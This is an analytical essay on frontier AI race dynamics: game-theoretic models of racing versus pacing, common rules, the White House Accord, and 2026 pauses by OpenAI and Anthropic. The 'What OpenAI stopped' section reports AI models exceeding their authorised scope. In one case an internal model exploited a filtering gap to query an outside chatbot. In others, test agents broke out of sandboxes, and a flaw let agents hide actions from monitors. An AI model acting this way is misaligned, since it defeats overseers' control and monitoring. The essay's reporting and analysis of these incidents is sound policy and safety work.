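But somebody must do the research. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.6, pacing would be worth 0.417 to each developer instead of 0.4. Suppose the research cost the equivalent of 0.025. It would be worth doing, because the two developers together would gain 0.033. However, neither would pay for it alone, because each would gain only 0.017. They would have to share the cost, or a government or charity would have to pay.

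Developers that are already racing have even less reason to pay for faster safety research. If the hazard is constant, racing is worth 1/(2 + *h*) for every value of *g* below 1, so they gain nothing from faster research unless it makes them willing to pace. If the hazard grows with distance from the safety level, they gain something, but they still share that gain with their rival.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a similar simplification by assuming that safety improves with research time at a rate that no player chooses and that is the same for all. The paper describes letting players choose how much to invest in safety as the natural next step. Its preliminary analysis suggests that players who invest different amounts would come to see their own systems as less dangerous than their rivals', which would give them a further reason to deploy first. If so, spending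 on safety could make a developer less willing to wait.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also takes into account how developers divide their research, but keeps that division constant over time. It separates the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, the hazard that each developer imposes on others, and the contest between them. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the contest accounts for the entire gap between the two cutoffs. If *b* were zero, the cutoffs would coincide, and there would be no range of hazards in which expectations alone determined whether developers race or pace.

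A constant *g* also means that a pause never slows safety research. This may be wrong if researchers need to study more capable models to learn how to control them.

### A hazard that nobody can measure

Alder and Birch know the hazard exactly and always agree on where the safety level is, but real developers know neither the hazard nor the safety level. If both developers thought that hazards of 0.3 and 1.2 were equally likely, racing would be worth 0.374 on average. That is the same as with a known hazard of about 0.68, which is lower than the average hazard of 0.75. Uncertainty makes racing look somewhat better because a mild hazard raises the value of racing by more than a severe one lowers it.

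If developers raced for one unit of time without a disaster, they should raise their estimate of the chance that the hazard is mild from 50% to 71%. The evidence justifies this update, but if the hazard is in fact severe, their good luck would mislead them into growing more confident as they kept taking the risk.

A hazard may also persist after everyone has stopped. In the September model, a pause lets safety catch up and the danger ends, but *Racing to Ruin* discusses a version in which the danger remains at whatever level the race has reached. Developers then compare the profit from going further with a deterrent, which equals the increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the present hazard. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and one more unit of capability adds 0.1 to the hazard. The deterrent is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 when the hazard is 0.1, but only 0.1 when the hazard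 is 0.9. Companies that already expect a disaster have little left to protect, so a severe hazard that is no longer rising cannot stop the race.

Disagreement about the hazard may be a bigger obstacle to pacing than uncertainty about rivals' models. If Alder believes the hazard is 0.3 and Birch believes it is 0.8, Alder will race even if each can see every model the other builds. An evaluator who reports only on capability cannot change Alder's decision. Alder would need evidence about the danger itself, and that evidence would have to be strong because Alder profits from doubting the danger.

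## One developer's restraint compared with a rule for all

A developer that takes the danger seriously can slow down alone or press for a common rule that limits every developer. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares the two options in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper. All the paper's numbers describe an illustrative scenario. The 18-month race, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* and are judgements rather than measurements.

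### Three labs and their chips

Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%. The lab picks a share for capability research and keeps it throughout the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The supply of chips doubles every six months whatever the labs do.

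Three labs compete for a commercial prize worth three times what each would own without it. Labs that deploy earlier have a better chance of winning, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. But if any lab loses control of its AI, all three lose everything, including the prize.

Delay can reduce this danger because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of that research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by nearly two thirds. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches the capability levels of those months, but it also spends longer at them, with dangerous models in use. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong their exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them.

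### Why halving research costs only four months

A lab that uses 50% of its chips for research finishes in 18 months. Halving that share to 25% lengthens the time to 22.1 months, rather than doubling it to 36. Research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, so a lab using half as many chips works 71% as fast and would finish in 25.5 months if the chip supply stayed the same. The time is shorter than that because the supply grows, so a lab that takes longer has more chips for its final work.

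If *x* is the research share in percent and *T* the arrival date in months, Gan's formula becomes

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

The bracket equals 1.83. When *x* is 25, the square root is 1.41 and the right-hand side comes to 3.59. Since 2 to the power of 1.84 is 3.59, *T* is 12 × 1.84, or 22.1 months.

The same formula gives 69 months for a share of 0.06%. That is less than four times as long as for a share about 800 times larger. By then the supply of chips would have grown about 2,900-fold. It is hard to see who would pay for that many chips while AI models barely improved, and Gan lists the assumed growth of computing power among the model's limits.

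### Two causes of excess speed

Suppose that Alder, Birch and a third lab, Cedar, are level, and that Alder considers arriving a month later. Alder would lose 0.25% of what it expects to own by receiving its income later, and another 2.5% because its chance of the prize would fall by about 1.7 percentage points from one third. Its delay would remove only a third of the danger that all three labs would remove by waiting together. So Alder accepts the delay only if a month's wait by all three would cut the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

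Under a common rule, no lab falls behind a rival by delaying. Each lab loses 0.25% by waiting a month, and the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the cumulative hazard by more than that.

The gap between 8.3% and 0.25% therefore has two causes. The contest for the prize adds 7.5%. The other 0.5% is the hazard externality, the risk that each lab imposes on the other two and ignores. Removing either cause changes the outcome a great deal:

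| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest remains, but each lab counts the risk to the others | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The contest is gone, but each lab ignores the risk to the others | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months come from the arrival formula. If the contest is removed first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the externality is removed first, then removing the contest accounts only for the drop from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. Alder's 2.5% loss in the contest becomes 7.5% only because Alder counts a third of the danger.

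Gan also tries a scenario in which full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, an average of 44%.

Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so these percentages don't measure how strongly real companies compete. If arriving early mattered half as much, the labs would put 8% of their computing power into research, take 29 months and face a 49% chance of catastrophe. The short market leads of recent years suggest a weaker contest than Gan's, unless companies are racing for a much larger prize at the end.

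A 69-month takeoff is also longer than any government is likely to impose. If a common rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

### When one lab slows down alone

Gan then holds one lab to a lower share and lets the other two respond:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had the same limit | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
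|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the top row, Alder has almost stopped. If Birch and Cedar stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 61%. Instead they slow to 35%, because each now has a roughly even chance of the prize and so has more to lose. This lowers the risk to 57%.

Rivals do not always respond this way. When the prize is worth three times a lab's other value, they ignore a very small slowdown by one lab. With a smaller prize they would speed up, so leading by example could backfire.

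Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn are more hopeful about leading by example in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, explains that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The commitment would have to be more than a promise, because in Gan's model a lab that had adopted the low share would gain by speeding up again.

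### If every lab published its findings

Gan claims that publishing research would slow the labs, even though publishing normally helps others go faster. The claim concerns an ideal case in which all three labs publish every capability finding at once. They then work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead. Extra research by Alder would bring every lab's arrival forward equally, so Alder would gain no advantage in the contest.

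The externality disappears as well. Alder's extra research now makes up a third of a common effort, so it moves Alder's arrival date by a third as much as before. It adds to the shared danger in the same proportion. Alder therefore faces the same trade-off between earlier income and danger as it would under a common rule, and chooses the same slow pace.

Real publication would be slower or less complete than the model assumes. A lab that delayed publication would keep its head start during the delay, and one that kept some research private would again have a reason to race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too, and misuse, since the only catastrophe it considers is loss of control. It assumes that the prize stays the same size when no lab can lead. If shared knowledge shrank the prize, investors might stop funding the research, which would slow the labs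 for a different reason.

Sharing internal models with rivals would weaken the motive to race in the same way, provided the labs actually shared everything. It would not give a lagging lab an immediate boost here, because Gan's labs start level.

### Whether more labs mean more danger

In Gan's scenario, two racing labs use 11% of their computing power for research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three labs use 50% and face a 75% chance. Four labs use 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance. Each new lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and every lab then takes into account a smaller fraction of the total danger.

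This comparison holds the total hazard constant for a given research share, so adding a fourth lab makes each of the other three less dangerous. If each lab adds its own full hazard, a lab may do less research as the field grows. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates as the number of labs goes from one to five, but this is a numerical finding and not a proof.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, even though the companies in their model divide a fixed pool of resources, while the labs in Gan's model each bring their own chips. This agreement makes the conclusion somewhat more credible. However, both models include a reward for arriving first, and neither would capture any safety benefit of having more labs, such as labs finding one another's mistakes.

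They differ more on policy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on danger depends on how many companies compete. UChicago Harris explains that when there are few, extra resources can let them spend more on safety as well as speed, so a limit on computing power could do harm. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project might also help, partly by encouraging private companies to be more careful.

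### Where the calibration fails

Gan cannot find a contest strength that makes labs choose 50% if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. In the 18-month scenario, a month's delay cuts the hazard by 10.8% through extra safety knowledge and adds 2.6% through longer exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, the same danger is concentrated in half the time, so the cut becomes 11.0% and the addition 6.4%, and waiting is worth much less. A lab at 50% would then do better by almost stopping or by racing flat out. If Gan keeps the original contest strength, the labs race at 95%.

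Gan cites the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for this period, which range from 9 to 18 months. The main calibration therefore breaks down for part of that range.

The case for blaming the contest also fails if full speed carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe. The danger is then so small that impatience and the externality push labs past 50% even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan argues, reasonably, that the chance given a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. But anyone who thinks it is 10% even then cannot use these results to blame the contest.

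Another weak point is the effectiveness of safety research, which Gan sets by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The calibration would fail if the pause lowered the chance only to 50%, or if more than about 79% of the danger came from powerful models in use rather than from training stronger ones.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It asks each company for four layers of protection:

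- controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single method of testing. Its wording is also weak, as a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the American government points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly about standards. Trump called the accord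 "morally binding", whereas the agreements the official negotiated were required by law to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each lab still demands an 8.3% cut in hazard before it accepts a month's delay. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would still let each lab set its own pace. Gan's prediction follows almost directly from the setup of the model, which has no auditors. A lab would slow down if an auditor found a serious fault and the board stopped work until engineers repaired it.

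Audits could still make the race safer by getting labs to spend more on safety:

| Safety share at every lab | Research share when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The labs cancel part of the benefit by racing faster, but a 25% safety share at all three labs would still reduce the danger slightly more than one lab's almost complete stop. The model may also exaggerate how much of the benefit the labs would cancel, because in the bottom row they spend everything on research and safety and serve no customers, which a company with bills to pay could not do. However, the accord does not ask for any particular level of safety spending.

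Audits might also help labs trust each other, since in Fudenberg and Koh's work pacing without a rule is easier to sustain when labs learn of a rival's progress sooner. But companies need not publish audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, so a rival may learn nothing from them.

### The case against a common rule

Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Gan's model partly supports this concern, because its common rule sets the pace that earns the three labs the most in total, which is also the pace a cartel would choose. The calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better models and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so the best pace for society could be faster or slower.

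A limit on the share of chips used for research would also favour the largest company. Suppose Alder has four times as many chips as Birch. If both use the same share for research, Alder's research goes twice as fast. Birch could partly make up for this by moving chips from customers to research, but not if a rule held both companies to 10%.

Companies may want common limits because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety, Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, so those that ask for such a rule are not necessarily trying to shut out newcomers. But if they agree on limits among themselves, they risk breaking competition law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI. A limit set by law would largely avoid that problem. OpenAI's *A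 blueprint for a federal framework* says that no single lab should decide the pace and that the choice belongs to democratic processes. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act now before Congress covers risk management, company governance and outside evaluation, which are much the same topics as those in the accord.

Foreign rivals are a harder problem. Suppose Cedar is a foreign lab outside the rule and stays at 50% while Alder and Birch drop to 0.06%. By Gan's formulas, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 40%. But Cedar would arrive 51 months ahead and, if no catastrophe happened, would have about a 96% chance of winning the prize. An official who cared only about catastrophe would accept that trade, while one who cared about national power almost certainly would not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate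 a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue between the United States and China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

Even a rule that bound everyone would need inspectors who could tell how a lab used its chips, and the same chips can train a stronger model or serve customers. A very strict rule is harder to enforce because even a tiny violation gives a lab a large advantage. If all three labs had agreed on 0.06% of their computing power and Alder secretly used 1%, Alder would arrive about 23 months early and raise its chance of the prize from one third to about three quarters. Inspectors would have to notice the diversion of less than a hundredth of its computing power. Under the milder rule of 7.7%, one extra percentage point would bring Alder's arrival forward by less than a month. The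 milder rule leaves far more danger, but a government would have a much better chance of enforcing it.

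## Promises, pauses and warnings in practice

Without a common rule, a developer's restraint depends on what it has promised and whether it keeps the promise when doing so becomes difficult. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists two promises that recur in developers' published policies: to stop deploying models, and to stop developing them, if a dangerous capability appears before suitable protections are ready.

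### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a strict promise of this kind in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own security and testing requirements. If Anthropic could not meet the requirements for the next level, it would pause training more powerful models. It reserved the right to loosen these rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was close.

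At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for about six months.

In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception. It might lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because its own model would then add little risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

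Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It would publish safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

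In the simple game between Alder and Birch, that argument is sound if releasing alone yields 4, because a company that keeps its promise then gets 1. If releasing alone yields only 2.5, a believable promise from Alder makes it worthwhile for Birch to wait. A promise that lapses whenever Birch is close behind does not assure Birch that Alder will wait, but a promise to pause if Birch pauses too would, provided each company could check on the other.

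Anthropic later pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critic's newsletter Tech Trenches. The newsletter dismissed this in June as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. The objection is serious when there are many developers, but weaker if only the two or three leaders have to agree.

### Clauses about rivals

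The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar exception. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, and it must announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

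Google DeepMind said in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same year does not appear to state such a condition explicitly, but it has a similar effect.

Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Under that wording, the promise would not apply if a rival's model already gave attackers the same help.

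These exceptions make some sense for misuse. If a criminal can get the same help from Birch, Alder's refusals stop very little. But each additional developer can call its own contribution small. Suppose Birch's unguarded model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 5%, and each additional unguarded model adds half a percentage point. Eight more developers could each decide that half a point does not matter, and together they would raise the chance to 9%.

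The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control. A badly trained model at Birch does not make one at Alder less dangerous, so Alder's safeguards are worth about as much as before.

### What OpenAI stopped

The second half of 2026 tested these promises. OpenAI and Anthropic held back in six ways:

| Measure | Timing | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its reinforcement learning | two weeks in summer; its largest planned run waits until 28 August | the break-in at Hugging Face | sales of existing models |
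| OpenAI stops training its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | a model in training reached the internet | service to customers |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | planned for October | the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | release of GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic delays pre-training its next model | November to January, or later | better security and alignment | sales and other research |
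| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | until its safeguards improve | weak detection of misuse | sales of current models |
| Anthropic limits internal use of a frontier model | no dates given | further testing and monitoring | limited use by staff |

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused the part of its reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company started its largest planned run ten days after the announcement. It began releasing its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the pause did not keep the model off the market for long.

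The September pause followed a smaller incident, which Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) describes. An internal model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It exploited a gap in OpenAI's filtering of internet address lookups to question an outside chatbot, which its task did not allow. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours.

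OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Researchers had given them code and hints, more help than a model would normally have. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit without its monitors detecting them.

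OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Some headlines the next day read as if training had just restarted. For 22 days, a rival that relied on public statements could have believed that OpenAI was still paused. An agreement to pause together would be hard to maintain if companies announced their pauses within days but took three weeks to announce their restarts.

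OpenAI itself decided that its repairs were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

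While the pause was still in force, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra would not come out in October as planned. OpenAI withheld that model because of a fault in it, but still released GPT-6.1 Sol and then GPT-6.2, and its business otherwise went on much as before.

### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic announced its measures in one essay, and press accounts mixed them up. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's public release. But in the passages Johnson quotes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) treats the pause in releases as a separate decision with no fixed length. It will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests.

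Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay of at least six weeks applies to pre-training, the first main stage of training. The model does not exist yet. In Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei says that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security progress is unsatisfactory in January.

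Anthropic loses sales immediately if it withholds a finished model, and it has already paid for the training. If it instead starts the next model late, it loses no sales until that model would have been ready. A late start also postpones the dangers that exist before release, such as theft of the weights or misuse by staff, which a delayed launch does not affect.

Anthropic is using the time partly to move staff into safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already transferred dozens of technical staff and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also improving its pre-training data, which a company would probably do before a large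 training run anyway.

Six weeks is substantial if, as Amodei says, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, whereas OpenAI's 11 days would use up about an eighth. But outsiders cannot check the length because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins.

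The same newsletter reports that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a recent decision to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month". If this was the same delay, Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before the essay and disclosed it to investors as a business risk. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the filing makes it more likely that the delay is real.

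Amodei's account of the race suggests that Anthropic lacked the significant lead that would have called for a pause under version 3.0 of its policy. It therefore held back more in November than this weakened policy seems to have required. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents the voluntary measures as experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to repeat them.

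Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise is broader than the 2023 one but much vaguer, because he names no test that would trigger it. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks AI can be built safely nor how Anthropic would find out that he was wrong.

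### Why they held back

A developer might hold back because it fears a disaster that would harm everyone, trusts its rivals to slow down too, or wants to protect its reputation and legal position.

Trust in rivals explains very little of OpenAI's September pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with staff by 11 September. OpenAI paused nine days later without any agreement to coordinate. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company later said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

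Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so it was not slowing down when Anthropic postponed its training run. Anthropic may have hoped to influence its rivals without counting on them to follow. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy a responsible practice once they see that it attracts staff or customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic.

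Fear of disaster explains Anthropic's delay better than OpenAI's pauses. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and it affects a model that nobody has trained. OpenAI stopped after particular failures and resumed once it thought it had repaired them, though it accepts that future models may find other gaps. The repairs may simply have taken eleven days, but a company that feared a general loss of control would have had reason to wait for more than repairs.

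The evidence for concern about reputation and the law is more direct. In September, Altman said that shifting attention to safety would have drawbacks but would be worthwhile to maintain confidence in American developers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of those organisations might sue. Selling a model that was known to exceed its authorised scope would have increased that legal risk.

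The public learned from a newspaper report that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved. This is evidence against reputation as the main motive, because a company seeking credit for caution would probably have announced the decision itself. Fear of liability could still explain it, because a company that fears liability has the same reason to withhold a faulty model whether or not anyone is watching.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

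A chip shortage is another possible motive. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused training to free chips for customers, but the shortage would have meant it gave up less by pausing, since the freed chips could serve customers.

The motives would lead to different behaviour in situations that have not all arisen yet:

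| Main motive | A rival speeds up | Nobody outside can see the restraint | Engineers fix the fault, but the wider danger remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a shared disaster | keeps waiting if its own model adds much of the danger | waits anyway | keeps waiting |
| Trust in rivals | stops waiting | waits while it still trusts them | waits while they do |
| Reputation | waits while the public is paying attention | has little reason to wait | resumes when criticism fades |
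| Legal position | waits while it could be liable | waits if a court could find out later | resumes when lawyers are satisfied |

Suppose that when Anthropic decides in January whether to start training, its alignment work is unfinished and Google has just released a stronger model. Extending the delay would be good evidence of fear, especially if the extension is costly and gets little publicity. If Anthropic starts on schedule, outsiders would need to know whether it had met a standard set in advance. Dated internal records could show this, and an outside evaluator could confirm them.

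### When a warning looks like a tactic

A company that sees a danger may want to persuade its rivals to slow down too. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, examines why they may not listen. In its model, two competing labs each have a private early warning system. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning may suspect that its rival has exaggerated the danger to slow it down.

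A hypothetical example shows how quickly suspicion can weaken good evidence. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 20% chance of serious danger. Alder's test raises an alarm 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% if it is not. If Birch trusts Alder completely, an alarm raises its estimate to 69%.

If Birch thinks there is an even chance that Alder would announce an alarm whatever the test showed, the same announcement raises Birch's estimate of the danger only to 30%. If Birch will slow down only when it thinks danger is more likely than not, even a one-in-seven chance that Alder would do this is enough to keep Birch racing, though Alder may be telling the truth.

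Selective disclosure has a similar effect without any outright lie. Even if there is no danger, Alder has a 65% chance of at least one alarm when it runs ten independent tests of this kind. If it always shows Birch only its most alarming result, an alarm should raise Birch's estimate to only 28%, instead of 69%. The paper finds that disclosing evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence. A lab that wants others to believe its warnings should therefore show its reassuring results too.

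The paper's other main result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its history. In this trap, labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and then even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action.

A numerical example shows how history could matter. Suppose the safety project would prevent a disaster that would cost Alder 100. The project costs Alder 10 if Birch runs one too, and 40 if Birch does not, because Birch then gets ahead. Birch faces the same costs and benefits. If both labs are already running projects, each will continue as long as it puts the chance of disaster above 10%. If neither lab is running one, neither will start alone unless it puts the chance above 40%. A warning that puts the chance at 30% therefore changes nothing if the labs have been racing, although it would be enough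 reason for them to continue projects they had both already begun.

### Who gains from a slower race

Calls for pacing invite this suspicion. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must slow AI improvement so that risk prevention can keep up. He acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture, which means using regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Altman also supported pacing. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports him saying that safety, rather than business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

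Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that the law proposed in Amodei's second essay would let the leading companies write the rules and shut others out, Freedom Bunker reports. He also objected that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier developers, so it would not directly burden a small video company. It could still burden a small company that wanted to become a frontier developer. He also wants chip export controls to continue, which would help American companies compete with Chinese ones.

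Other parts of his proposal would burden Anthropic. Thezvi quotes him as opposing any weakening of companies' liability for harm, and as saying that complying with an AI law should not protect them from that liability. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas. A company that mainly wanted legal protection would ask for the opposite. However, these are positions in an essay, and Anthropic's lobbying on an actual bill would be better evidence.

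According to Diario TI, Amodei would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements than limit computing power. Such a rule could correct a weakness of the race that Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which neither developer wants to pay for safety research that helps both. Alder would have to do the safety work before moving to a stronger model, so the work would bring it a private benefit. The rule would also favour companies that already have large safety teams.

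On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI also wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Both companies are therefore asking for a rule that would also bind their rivals. A suspicious rival can infer little from the request alone, because a sincere company and a self-interested one could both make it.

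### Making a warning credible

The early-warning paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. Some of the evidence from 2026 meets that standard, because competitors did not have to take OpenAI's word for it. Hugging Face could examine its own systems after the July break-in. When OpenAI said its agents had found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, Brotli's maintainers released updated versions and published a record of the flaw.

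Evidence about a company's internal research is harder to share, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's findings showed. An embedded evaluator could vouch for a warning without revealing the details. In the example where Birch thinks there is an even chance of a false alarm, an evaluator who exposed more than about 71% of false alarms would make the remaining warnings credible enough for Birch to slow down. The threat of exposure would also discourage Alder from raising false alarms.

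Johnson names METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators embedded in Anthropic with "employee-like access". OpenAI followed Anthropic in committing to such access. Thezvi says neither company has fully kept this commitment, because both have intellectual property to hide and full access is expensive and inconvenient. Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation may also hesitate to offend it. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, which would remove the need for an invitation.

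Written risk assessments are easier to manipulate than direct evaluations. Thezvi doubts anyone could specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law while keeping its own separate scaling policy. An evaluator who can question staff and look at unreleased models is more likely to notice what a report leaves out.

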